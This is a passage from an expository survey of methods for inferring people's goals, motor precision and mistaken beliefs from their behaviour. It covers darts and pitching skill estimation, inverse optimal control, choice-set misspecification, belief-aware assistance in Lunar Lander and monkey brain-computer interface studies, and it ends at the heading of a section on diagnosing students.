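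Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested JEEDS on simulated players, mostly with a dartboard whose numbers were shuffled before each throw. Over 1,000 throws, it estimated σ accurately for players who followed the exponential rule and for players who sometimes chose the best target and otherwise chose at random. An older method compares the player's average score with the score a perfect decision-maker would earn at each level of σ. It therefore counts bad choices as bad aim, and it was accurate only for players who chose well. A version of JEEDS that kept separate beliefs about σ and β, instead of one belief about each combination, also failed on the shuffled board.

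Estimating β was much harder. On a board with a radius of 170 millimetres, the estimates became very inaccurate once σ exceeded about 100 millimetres. A player that unsteady scatters darts over the whole board wherever they aim, and many targets give them nearly the same expected score. The estimates of β were better in a game that counts down from 201 to zero and has to end on a double. For that game, the method replaces V with a value that includes the player's future throws, made with the same imprecision.

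JEEDS describes a player's precision with a single number that never changes. Real players may miss by more vertically than horizontally, and they tire. Describing the shape of the errors takes three numbers (the horizontal spread, the vertical spread and the correlation between horizontal and vertical errors). A grid as fine as the one in the darts tests would then need about 1.2 million combinations instead of 1,089.

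Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, replace the grid with a particle filter, which keeps a changing set of guesses. Each of its 1,000 guesses, or particles, consists of the three numbers and a value of β. The filter works as follows:

1. After each throw, it multiplies the weight of every guess by the probability of the landing point under that guess, using the same sum over hidden targets.
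2. When too few guesses still fit well, it draws a new set. Nine-tenths are copies of the old guesses, drawn in proportion to their weights, and the rest are random.
3. It shifts every guess slightly, which lets the set follow a player whose skill is changing.

The estimate is the weighted average of the guesses. The experimenters measured the difference between the estimated and true error distributions with the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. After 100 throws by players with randomly chosen error shapes, the particle filter's average divergence was between 1 and 2. For JEEDS it was about 9 with perfect decision-makers and between 12 and 15 with the others. The two methods did about equally well on the 14 percent of players whose errors were roughly symmetric, so most of the improvement came from modelling the shape. When a player's precision changed suddenly,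 the particle filter soon recovered, but JEEDS never fully did. Gradual change was harder for both, and the particle filter's error was still rising at the end.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also applied both methods to fastballs thrown by six Major League pitchers, three who rarely walked batters in 2021 and three who often did. They took the payoffs from a separate model that predicted how good each pitch location was against a given batter. On average, both methods found a smaller spread for the pitchers who rarely walked batters, but with the particle filter, nearly all of the difference came from one pitcher, Jake Diekman. The two methods' estimates for individual pitchers can also differ widely. If Jacob deGrom aimed at the middle of the strike zone, he would hit the zone 54 percent of the time according to JEEDS and 98 percent according to the particle filter. The data don't record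 where he was aiming, so there is no way to tell which estimate is closer.

### When the payoffs are unknown too

Both methods need the right payoffs. In the darts tests, one kind of simulated player tried to hide its skill. It chose the target farthest from the best one among those that earned a set fraction of the best expected score. JEEDS did not account for this motive, and on the dartboard it estimated σ less accurately for these players than for the others.

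In principle, an observer who doesn't know the payoffs can add them to the list of unknowns:

P(R, σ, β | data) ∝ P(R, σ, β) · Π Σ P(t | R, σ, β) φ(x; t, σ)

The sum runs over the hidden targets and the product over the throws. But now σ affects what the observer concludes about the goal. Suppose that in the counter game, the observer knows where the zones are but not the size of the prize G or the penalty L. The best target is then

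0.5 + σ² ln(1 + L/G)

If the player aims at 1.19 and the observer knows that σ is 1, the observer can infer that the penalty is as large as the prize. An observer who thinks σ is 0.5 will infer that the penalty is 15 times as large as the prize, and one who thinks σ is 2 will infer that it is about a fifth as large.

The scatter of the landings can correct this if the player always aims at the same place. An observer who doesn't assume that, and doesn't know what form the payoffs take, can't tell the player with σ = 1 from one with a perfectly steady hand and different payoffs, however many throws of this one game they see. The first player's landings follow a bell curve centred on 1.19. The second, with β = 1, would produce exactly the same curve if the reward for landing at *x* were −(x − 1.19)²/2. This second player likes 1.19 best and chooses somewhat unreliably.

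Changing the game can distinguish an imprecise player from one who likes 1.19. If the game stops penalizing landings below 0, the imprecise player's best target moves to 0.5, while the other player still aims at 1.19. The shuffled dartboards serve a similar purpose. The observer can also determine σ separately with a known-goal task, in which the observer is told the player's goal. For example, the observer can ask the player to hit a marked line, then measure the misses.

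Even if the observer knows σ, an imprecise player reveals less about the goal than a precise one. The player's choice depends only on V, the reward averaged over all the places where the counter might stop, and this averaging blurs any detail much narrower than σ. If a player misses by ten centimetres, a one-centimetre bullseye hardly affects where they aim, even if they very much want to hit it.

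These calculations also assume that players know how imprecise they are. An overconfident player whose σ is 1 but who believes it is 0.1 will aim at 0.51. An observer who knows the true σ but is unaware of the overconfidence will conclude that the penalty is less than a hundredth of the prize. The player has a false belief about what their own hand will do, much like a false belief about what a lever does.

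### Movements that are noisier when they are larger

Throwing a dart involves one choice of target, but reaching for a cup takes a continuous series of commands, which the person corrects along the way. Inferring the goal of such a movement is usually called inverse optimal control. It describes goals as costs to minimise, where a cost is a negative reward.

Errors in human movement tend to grow in proportion to the command, so a large, fast movement is less accurate than a small, slow one. This affects where people aim in much the same way as the penalty in the counter game. Suppose a hand is a distance *d* from a cup and the person makes a single movement of intended length *u*. The actual length is u + cuε, where ε is a standard normal variable and *c* measures how quickly the noise grows. The person pays the squared distance left over plus an effort cost of ru². On average, this comes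 to

(d − u)² + c²u² + ru²

which is smallest when

u = d / (1 + c² + r)

The noise discourages large movements exactly as effort does. If c = 0.5, someone who doesn't mind effort (r = 0) will aim to move 8 centimetres towards a cup 10 centimetres away. An observer who ignores the noise will infer an effort cost of 0.25. A robot with a perfectly accurate arm, given this cost, will also stop 2 centimetres short, although the person would want it to reach the cup.

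If the noise had the same size for every movement, it would add the same amount to the cost of every choice and leave *u* unchanged. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) shows that this distinction also holds for longer movements if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. The average path depends only on the costs if the noise is constant, but it also depends on the noise if the noise grows with the command. In that case, an observer needs to know the noise to interpret even the average path.

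In the single reach, *c* can be calculated from the scatter. The person's 8-centimetre movements have a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, so *c* must be 0.5, which explains the entire shortfall and leaves r = 0. Karg and colleagues propose an algorithm that alternates between estimating costs and estimating noise until the model reproduces both the average path and the scatter around it. In simulations, the algorithm found parameters that reproduced both. The estimated costs may still differ from the true ones, since different parameters may produce the same average and scatter.

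### Tracking what the person perceives

People also see and feel the positions of their limbs imperfectly, and they act on their estimates. An observer with a good camera may know better than the person where the person's hand is, but can't see the person's estimate or the commands to their muscles.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a method that works from the recorded movement alone. Its model has three parts:

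x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + constant noise + noise proportional to u(t)

y(t) = Hx(t) + constant noise + noise proportional to x(t)

u(t) = −L(t) x̂(t)

The first line describes how the state *x*, such as the position and speed of the hand, responds to the command *u*. The second describes what the person perceives, and the third is the person's rule for turning an estimate of the state, x̂, into a command. The matrices A, B and H describe the body and the senses. L depends on the person's cost function and on the noise.

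To test a set of costs, the observer has to calculate how probable the recorded movement would be for a person with those costs:

1. Find the person's best control rule L, and the best way for them to update their estimate from what they perceive. Each depends on the other, so the algorithm improves them in turn.
2. Start with a probability distribution over the person's estimate of the state, which the observer can't see.
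3. From that distribution and the recorded state, predict the next state and the person's next estimate.
4. Compare the recorded next state with the prediction to get its probability.
5. Use the recorded state to update the distribution over the person's estimate, and repeat from step 3.

The likelihood of the costs is the product of the probabilities from step 4, and the algorithm searches for the costs that maximize it. The noise that grows with the command makes the exact distributions intractable, so the method approximates them with Gaussians with the same mean and variance.

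In a simulated reaching task, Schultheis and colleagues recovered the costs assigned to effort, to still moving at the end, and to still accelerating at the end. The typical error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. It rose to 1.766 when the observer's model left out the noise that depends on the command or the state. It was still 0.702 when the model included constant noise of the right average size, which an observer of real movements would not normally know. Modeling a person's imprecision poorly can therefore badly distort the inferred costs, even when the overall amount of noise is right.

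These tests gave the observer the correct noise and inferred only the costs. Schultheis and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that movement researchers often have good measurements of their subjects' noise but know little about their costs. They also fitted the model to the reaches of a rhesus monkey trained to move its hand from a central point to a target and hold it there. Movements simulated with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the real ones, but there is no independent measure of the monkey's costs.

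### Liking the light or needing it to see

A follow-up study, *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023), extends the approach to non-linear systems, such as an arm with two joints, and infers noise and costs together. To simplify the problem, it approximates the dynamics as linear around the recorded movement. In four simulated tasks, the method estimated the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. The baseline was a maximum-entropy method, which doesn't model perception and treats unexplained variation as randomness in the person's choices.

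| Simulated task | Typical error with perception modelled | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The figures are median errors relative to the true values, over 100 sets of parameters with 50 movements each. The simulated agents followed the kind of model that the method assumes, so the table doesn't show how well the method would work on people who don't fit that model.

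Another test in the study concerned the goal more directly. An agent has to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side, and it sees its own position less clearly the farther it is from the light. A sensible agent first moves towards the light to locate itself, even if the target lies the other way. But an agent that simply liked being near the light might take the same detour, so the inference included one parameter for how quickly the agent's vision gets worse in the dark and another for how much it likes the light.

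The simulated agent had no preference for the light. From 100 of its trips, the new method inferred a preference close to zero and attributed the detour to poor vision. The baseline inferred the right target but attributed the detour to a preference for that side of the room. A robot with accurate position sensors would take an unnecessary detour if it learned this preference.

An observer can distinguish the two explanations because poor vision has other effects, such as making movements more variable in the dark. Straub and colleagues warn that with more unknown parameters, several combinations of values may fit the data equally well. The observer must also specify the form of the dynamics, the noise and the costs in advance to use their method.

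### Misjudging the distance or avoiding an overshoot

Such ambiguities occur even in simple tasks. Someone who keeps throwing a bean bag short of its target may think the target is closer than it is, mind overshooting more than undershooting, or be saving effort. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) studies when an observer can tell these causes apart.

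In the model, the person gets a noisy impression of the distance and combines it with a prior belief about how far away targets usually are. They then choose the throw with the lowest expected cost, allowing for their own motor noise. For most cost functions, there is no known formula for the best throw, so a computer would have to search for it again for every combination of parameters it considered. The method instead trains a neural network once, in about ten minutes, to give the best throw for any combination. It is called "amortised" because the slow computation is done in advance. After training, the method can draw 20,000 plausible sets of parameters for a person's 60 throws in about ten seconds.

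In simulations with the network, some parameters were hard to tell apart. A low prior mean (an expectation that targets are close) and a strong dislike of overshooting both produced short throws, and their inferred values were strongly correlated. Fixing either one at its true value improved the estimate of the other. The same happened with the prior mean and the penalty on effort. These ambiguities come from the model rather than from the network, because an exact formula, where one exists, gives the same correlations.

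The researchers could separate the prior from the effort cost by making the target harder to see on some trials, because people rely more on their prior when they see the target less clearly. In one simulated experiment, the prior was centred on 1.5 with a spread of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. If perceptual noise on that scale is 0.1, the prior gets a fifth of the weight, and a person estimates the distance of a target that appears to be at 3 as about 2.6. If the noise is 0.2, the prior gets half the weight and the estimate drops to 2.1. An effort cost shortens both throws by the same proportion, so they could infer the prior from the difference between the two conditions. With 45 trials at each level of noise, the estimates of both parameters were more precise than with 90 trials at either level alone.

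Existing human data rarely include this kind of variation. Straub, Niehues and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a given force. One bean-bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot far ones. In the fitted model, this resulted from a prior close to the actual average distance, and the fit slightly favoured a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently. For one person sliding the puck, the data weren't enough to distinguish between the cost functions. For one person in the force task, the inferred prior depended heavily on the cost function, so an observer who chose a cost function for convenience would also have unintentionally determined which beliefs they inferred.

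### What the person could have done

Equipment often makes some behaviours impossible for a demonstrator, rather than just hard to perform precisely. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright by coordinating all the joints, but this user spills three-quarters of the coffee even at their best.

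Movements that keep the cup upright are therefore missing from this user's choice set. If C is the choice set, ξ a complete demonstration and R(ξ) its total reward, the exponential rule becomes

P(ξ | R, C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′)), where the sum runs over the behaviours ξ′ in C

The demonstration is evidence about the goal only when compared with the alternatives in the set C. Conventional IRL fills this set with every movement the robot could make, including ones far beyond the user's ability.

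Suppose the robot considers two possible goals for the user, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling as much as possible. The reward is the negative of the fraction spilled under the first goal and the fraction itself under the second. The robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely and uses β = 4. The user can only spill 75 or 100 percent of the coffee and spills 75 percent in every demonstration.

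| Spills the robot thinks the user could produce | After one demonstration | After four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or 100% (correct) | 3 to 1 for keeping the coffee | 55 to 1 for keeping the coffee |
| 75% only | even | even |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 7 to 1 for spilling | 3,000 to 1 for spilling |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75% | 20 to 1 for spilling | 160,000 to 1 for spilling |

If the robot correctly identifies which movements the user could have made, it infers the right goal, even though it has never seen anyone achieve it. If it assumes the user has an expert's control, it becomes almost certain of the opposite goal. If it assumes the user had no alternative, it learns nothing about the goal, because the user would have moved the same way whatever the goal was.

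### Too many alternatives or too few

A robot will rarely know a person's exact choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the robot gets the set wrong. In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. For inference, an option that a person overlooks is as unavailable as one they can't carry out.

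Freedman and colleagues simulated people who crossed grids containing lava, choosing the best path from a randomly drawn choice set. The robot inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers then compared how well the robot performed, according to the true reward, with how well it would have done with the correct set. The median loss was zero in every condition, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. The averages differed a great deal:

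- When the best path was in both sets, the average loss was close to zero.
- When only the robot's set contained the best path, but it also included everything the person could do, the average loss was 0.23.
- When only the robot's set contained the best path and it left out some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7.

The last condition is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, as in the bottom row of the coffee table. In one such case, the person had to choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot considered only shorter, safer alternatives, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

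Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. They prove that if a person always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. They also prove that overestimating makes the robot too confident and underestimating makes it too cautious. In the grids, when the best path was in both sets, the opposite tended to happen. These results are compatible because the proofs assume that the robot also treats the person as a perfect chooser, so each extra option can only rule out goals. The robots in the grids allowed for unreliable choices, so an extra option could strengthen or weaken the evidence.

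The coffee example is consistent with both recommendations. The harm comes from alternatives that are better than the demonstration but beyond the person's ability. Leaving them out helps, as Jonnavittula and Losey advise. Adding worse alternatives that the person could have produced also helps. In the second row, it moves the robot from even odds to the right answer, and in the fourth, it lowers the odds favoring the wrong answer from 20 to 1 to 7 to 1. A robot should therefore be cautious about assuming skills people haven't shown, and should consider many ways they could have done worse. Freedman and colleagues drew their choice sets at random, but people's limitations mostly remove the difficult options.

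The robot can't rely on the user to demonstrate the worse alternatives, because a user who is trying to teach will avoid them. If a user with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, the chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

Jonnavittula and Losey's method instead generates alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, in three ways:

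- It adds small random deformations to the movement, as if the user's hand had slipped.
- It looks for a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands, by minimising the squared distance from the demonstration plus a penalty on the total size of the commands.
- It looks for a similar movement with steadier commands, by replacing that penalty with one on the changes from each command to the next.

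The robot assumes that anyone who could produce the demonstration could also have produced these sloppier or simpler versions. It adds them to the choice set with the demonstrations and applies the formula above. If the simpler versions spill more coffee, the robot infers that the user was trying to spill less.

In one study, ten students each used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. They had to move rubbish around an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee in a cup that tilted when the arm moved sideways. Given three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method estimated the reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL with all possible movements and a version that used only random deformations. Bayesian IRL learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. The participants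 also preferred what the new method had learned.

The experimenters assigned the goals, so they knew the true ones, and those goals suited the method. The method assumes that people want more of whatever distinguishes their demonstration from sloppier versions. Someone who deliberately pours out half a cup, when a simpler movement would have emptied it, therefore gives the robot the same evidence as someone trying not to spill any. The method's settings, such as how strongly to favour simple commands, determine which alternatives the robot treats as available to the person, and they may need to change with the task.

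## Learning a person's mistaken beliefs from tasks with known goals

People with steady hands and good equipment still miss if they are wrong about what their actions do. Suppose a player slides a puck across a floor and wants it to stop 10 metres away. A puck that starts at speed *v* stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between the puck and the floor, and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 m/s². The player believes that μ is 0.1, so they push the puck at 4.4 metres per second. But μ is really 0.2, and the puck stops after 5 metres.

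An observer who assumes that the player knows the floor's friction will infer that they wanted 5 metres. If the player's belief could be wrong, the observer can infer very little, because the speed determines only the product of the believed friction coefficient μ and the intended distance, which is v²/(2g), or 1 metre. Someone who believes μ is 0.1 and wants 10 metres pushes at the same speed as someone who knows it is 0.2 and wants 5, or someone who believes it is 0.05 and wants 20. Watching more pushes at the same unknown target doesn't help.

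A single push at a known target is enough to work out what the player believes the friction coefficient μ to be. Suppose the observer asks the player to hit a mark 4 metres away, and the player pushes at 2.8 metres per second. At that speed, the product of the intended distance and the believed μ is 0.4 metres, so the player must believe that μ is 0.1. The observer can then work out the intended distance of any push from its speed, even though the player has never hit a target.

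Errors in the estimated belief carry over to the inferred goals. If the player's speed varies by 5 percent between throws, an estimate of the believed friction from one throw with a known target can easily be off by 10 percent, and every distance inferred from it will be off by about as much. Repeating the known throw reduces this error, but only if the player doesn't learn from seeing the puck fall short. A player who has learned that μ is 0.2 will push at 6.3 metres per second to reach 10 metres, and an observer who still thinks the player believes μ is 0.1 will infer a target of 20 metres.

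### From actions to beliefs

Reddy and colleagues use the same two stages for longer tasks. They first learn a person's internal dynamics model from tasks with known goals, then use it to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. They assume this internal model has stopped changing, which is plausible for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control.

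The usual way to learn dynamics is to record states, actions and next states, and fit a model that predicts the next state. This gives the real dynamics, because the next state is what actually happened. What the person expected to happen shows only in which actions they chose. For the puck, a formula from physics connects the expectation to the action. In a longer task the connection runs through planning, and Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, has to work backwards through it:

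1. Give each training task *i* its own function Qᵢ, and give all the tasks a single internal dynamics model T̂. The reward functions Rᵢ are known.
2. Predict the person's actions from Qᵢ with the exponential rule, setting β to 1.
3. Measure how far each Qᵢ is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation under T̂:

   δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)], summed over next states s′

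4. Adjust every Qᵢ and T̂ together to make the following total as small as possible:

   −Σ log P(a | s, Qᵢ) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum in step 4 covers the recorded actions, and it is small when Qᵢ makes those actions probable. On its own, it would allow any values of Qᵢ that fitted the behaviour. The second sum covers all tasks, states and actions, and it penalises values that a person pursuing Rᵢ would not have arrived at if they believed T̂. Since the rewards are fixed, the only way to make both sums small for someone who keeps steering the wrong way is to change T̂, the beliefs attributed to them.

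Ideally δᵢ would be zero everywhere, but the algorithm penalizes nonzero values rather than forbidding them, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. A conference reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper called this penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. When there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks δᵢ only in a sample of them, collected by taking random actions in the real environment. In that case it also assumes that the person expects each action to have one definite result.

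Even when the goal is known, inferring a person's beliefs requires knowing β. Suppose a host asks the guest to run hot water on ten occasions, without letting them see the result, and the guest turns the lever to the right nine times. If the guest thinks that right gives hot water with probability *p*, the log-odds of turning right are β(2p − 1), which must equal log 9, or about 2.2, to match the nine turns. With β = 3, *p* is 0.87, so the guest is fairly sure that hot is on the right. With β = 10, *p* is only 0.61. The same nine turns could therefore come from an unreliable person with a firm belief or a reliable person with a weak one. If β is set to 1, as Reddy and colleagues do, the scale of the known rewards determines how reliable the person is assumed to be.

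### One task is not enough

One known throw was enough for the puck because the player's belief was a single number. An internal dynamics model usually has many more. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, T̂ has 9,408 free numbers, because it gives a probability for every next square after every move from every square. A person's policy for one task has only 147, three free probabilities for each square.

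With so much freedom, the algorithm can explain a person's actions in a single task by assuming that they expected each one to take them straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend using several tasks, because the same T̂ has to explain the person's actions in all of them. If the host only ever asks for hot water and the guest turns the lever right, the observer learns that the guest expects hot water on the right, but almost nothing about what they expect on the left, except that it isn't hot. If the host also asks for cold water and the guest turns left, the observer learns that the guest expects cold water there.

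The other remedy is to assume that the person's beliefs resemble reality. Reddy and colleagues' "action intent prior" allows the person to be wrong about which action has which effect, but not to expect effects that no action has:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a), summed over actions b

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that the person expects action *a* to do what action *b* really does. The guest who has hot and cold the wrong way round fits this description. On the grid, the assumption reduces the 9,408 unknown numbers to 588, so the policies for four tasks contain as many numbers as the beliefs do. Without it, even the policies for all 49 possible targets contain only 7,203 numbers, which is too few. Matching the counts doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

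Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users of such a grid, with 1,000 demonstrations of each training task. They scrambled the users' beliefs about the four direction keys, so that a user might press the key for down to go left. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. They were also more accurate when the scrambling was the same on every square than when it varied from place to place. The action intent prior helped when the scrambling was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

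Another simulated user had a more human-like misconception. They had to move an object to a target with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration, but believed that the keys controlled its speed and that objects have no inertia. As a result, the object kept overshooting the target and swinging back, or left the screen. The experimenters described the possible beliefs with eight numbers. Given 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, the algorithm recovered the user's belief that the object would stop as soon as they released the key. The action intent prior could not have represented this belief, because no real key press stops a moving object instantly.

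### From beliefs to goals, and to help

To infer an unknown goal, the observer keeps the estimated T̂ fixed and runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, using T̂ in place of the real dynamics to compute Q. Reddy and colleagues tried this on the grid with uniformly scrambled keys. They judged each inferred reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much true reward that policy collected. IRL failed under the assumption that users knew the keys, but recovered accurate rewards using their estimated beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs jointly did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

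That test used only simulated users, who actually planned with the beliefs the algorithm was meant to infer. One reviewer suggested also giving human players of the game described below a different objective, such as hovering. Reddy and colleagues' human study instead tested whether knowing a person's beliefs makes it possible to help them, which doesn't require inferring a reward function.

Their method of helping defines what a person wants at each moment as the next state they expect. When the user presses a control, the system

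1. uses T̂ to predict the state that the user expects to follow
2. compares this with the state that each available action would really lead to
3. carries out the action whose real result is closest to the expected one.

The system chooses the action *a* whose outcome most closely matches what the user expects, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between T̂(s′ | s, user's action) and T(s′ | s, a). If the puck player pushes at 4.4 metres per second, the system infers that they expect the puck to travel 10 metres, and pushes at 6.3 metres per second instead. If the guest turns the lever right for hot water, the system turns it left.

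This way of helping can't fix a bad plan, since the system carries out whatever the user is trying to do. It also fails if the user's mistaken belief is corrected. Once the puck player knows the real friction, they will push at 6.3 metres per second to reach 10 metres, and a system still using its old estimate of their belief will raise this to 8.9 metres per second and send the puck 20 metres.

### Landing a spacecraft

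Reddy and colleagues tested this kind of help on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying off the screen. The flags can be in nine places, each of which was treated as a separate training task. Everyone learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The experimenters varied which came first so that practice would not favour either condition.

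The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and the speed at which the game runs. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings and represented a player's beliefs as a set of weights on them. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings, so they then searched over speed alone. The players' actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. Forces are weaker in a slower game, and the researchers observed that people played as though they underestimated gravity.

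With help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average speed fell by 30 percent, and the number of actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, which made the craft easier to stabilise. The players also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
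|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Players felt much more strongly that the system was doing what they intended, even though it was overriding their commands. The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Even with help, most players still crashed fairly often (last row).

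The system helped each new participant using a model fitted to the unassisted play of everyone before them. As a check, after each participant finished, the researchers fitted a model to that person's play alone and confirmed that the two models were the same. The players therefore seem to have had much the same problem with the game, whatever it was.

### False beliefs or slow reactions

Reddy and colleagues treat the help's success as evidence for the estimated beliefs, since a person's real beliefs can't be observed directly. But a player who understands the physics perfectly and reacts slowly would also do better in a slower game. A reviewer of the paper raised a similar objection to the grid simulations, arguing that people who have watched the controls work should know what they do, so their mistakes may come only from having to choose in real time.

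Slow reactions and mistaken beliefs can easily look alike. Suppose a spacecraft descends at a steady speed and its engine, when fired, reduces that speed by 5 metres per second every second. To land gently from a speed of *v*, the pilot has to fire the engine at a height of v²/10. One pilot knows this but always fires 0.4 seconds late. Another reacts instantly but believes the engine slows the craft by 8.3 metres per second every second.

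| Speed of descent | Right height to fire | Pilot who is 0.4 seconds late | Pilot who overrates the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |

At 10 metres per second, nobody could tell these pilots apart. An observer who ignores reaction times will conclude that both overrate the engine. Assuming this belief predicts what both pilots do as long as the speed stays the same, but at 5 metres per second the prediction fails for the slow pilot. If the observer then uses the estimated belief to infer the slow pilot's goal, they will conclude that the pilot wants to hit the ground at about 4 metres per second.

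Reddy and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that a person knows the real dynamics but plans with a simplified version because planning takes effort. This person would make the same mistakes as someone who believed the simplified version, but could answer questions about the real dynamics correctly.

Other work by the same group makes the success of this help weaker evidence for any one cause. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes two more ways of helping people play Lunar Lander. In one, a computer copilot learned by trial and error to adjust the player's commands, with no model of the player's beliefs. It too let people switch between actions faster and stabilise the craft, so the rise from 18 to 84 actions per minute doesn't show that the players had false beliefs. The copilot also improved the performance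 of a simulated pilot whose defect was slowness. In the other, the system left the commands alone and exaggerated the tilt shown on the screen, by a different amount for each player, and players kept the craft more level. That approach treats the problem as a mistake about the craft's current state, not about how it responds to the controls.

The players may therefore have acted as if they believed the game was slow without actually believing it. The estimated model may still be good enough for helping them play the same game at the same speed, but it isn't good enough for some other purposes. Telling players how strong gravity is would correct a false belief but wouldn't speed up their reactions. A version of the game that paused after every move would help to separate the two problems, because players with slow reactions would stop making mistakes while those with false beliefs would keep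 making them. An observer who uses a belief estimated in one setting to infer goals in another also needs to know whether the belief will carry over, as the pilot at 5 metres per second shows.

### Monkeys controlling a cursor with their brains

An experiment on two rhesus monkeys could rule out more of the alternatives, because the researchers had built the dynamics themselves. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded tens of neurons in the part of each monkey's brain that controls movement, and used their activity to move a cursor on a screen. The cursor followed a rule that the experimenters had chosen:

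x(t) = Ax(t − 1) + Bu(t) + b

where *x* is the cursor's position and speed, *u* is the activity of the neurons, and the matrices A and B and the vector *b* determine how that activity moves the cursor. The monkeys had to move the cursor to a target, so their goal was known. They were good at it, succeeding almost every time and usually in under a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

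Golub and colleagues allowed for slow feedback from the start. A new target took 100 milliseconds to show up in one monkey's recorded activity and 133 in the other's. The monkeys' commands pointed at the target most accurately from roughly where the cursor was when they gave the command. If they had only been responding to what they had last seen, the commands would have been most accurate from where the cursor had been 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier. The monkeys were evidently predicting the cursor's movement during the delay.

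The researchers then estimated the rule the monkeys used to predict the cursor's movement, assuming that it had the same form but its own values of A, B and *b*. They started from the cursor as the monkey last saw it and applied the rule once for each command since then, which gave the position and direction of movement the monkey should have expected. They chose the values that made this expected movement point straight at the target as often as possible, and tested them on trials left out of the estimation.

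Under the estimated rules, the monkeys' aiming errors were about 65 percent smaller than the cursor's actual errors (70 percent for one monkey and 59 percent for the other). Even when the cursor wandered, most of the commands would have sent it straight to the target if it had worked the way the monkey apparently expected. Noise in the neurons or lapses of attention may explain the remaining third or so of the error.

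A rule with separate values for every neuron is flexible, and Golub and colleagues had chosen those values to make the commands look well aimed, so a good fit could have been misleading. To check, they simulated monkeys that knew the real rule but had neurons as noisy as the recorded ones. For these monkeys, the errors were larger under the estimated rule than under the real one, the reverse of what they had found in the real monkeys. They also shuffled the part of the neural activity that had no effect on the cursor. This left the cursor's movements the same, but the estimated rules no longer explained its errors.

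The shuffling test also shows that the observer has to record actions as well as their results, because the results alone may not reveal what someone expected. Many different patterns of neural activity move the cursor in the same way, but a monkey with a false belief expects them to have different effects. When Golub and colleagues estimated the monkeys' rules from cursor movements alone, the advantage disappeared.

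Even this experiment does not show how the monkeys made their predictions. Versions of the model that differed in how the monkeys tracked the cursor, including one in which they did not track it at all, had similar errors on new trials. All of the versions assumed that the monkeys meant to go straight to the target. Golub and colleagues present the estimated rule as a statistical description of the monkeys' expectations and make no claim about where it is in the brain.

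### Diagnosing students

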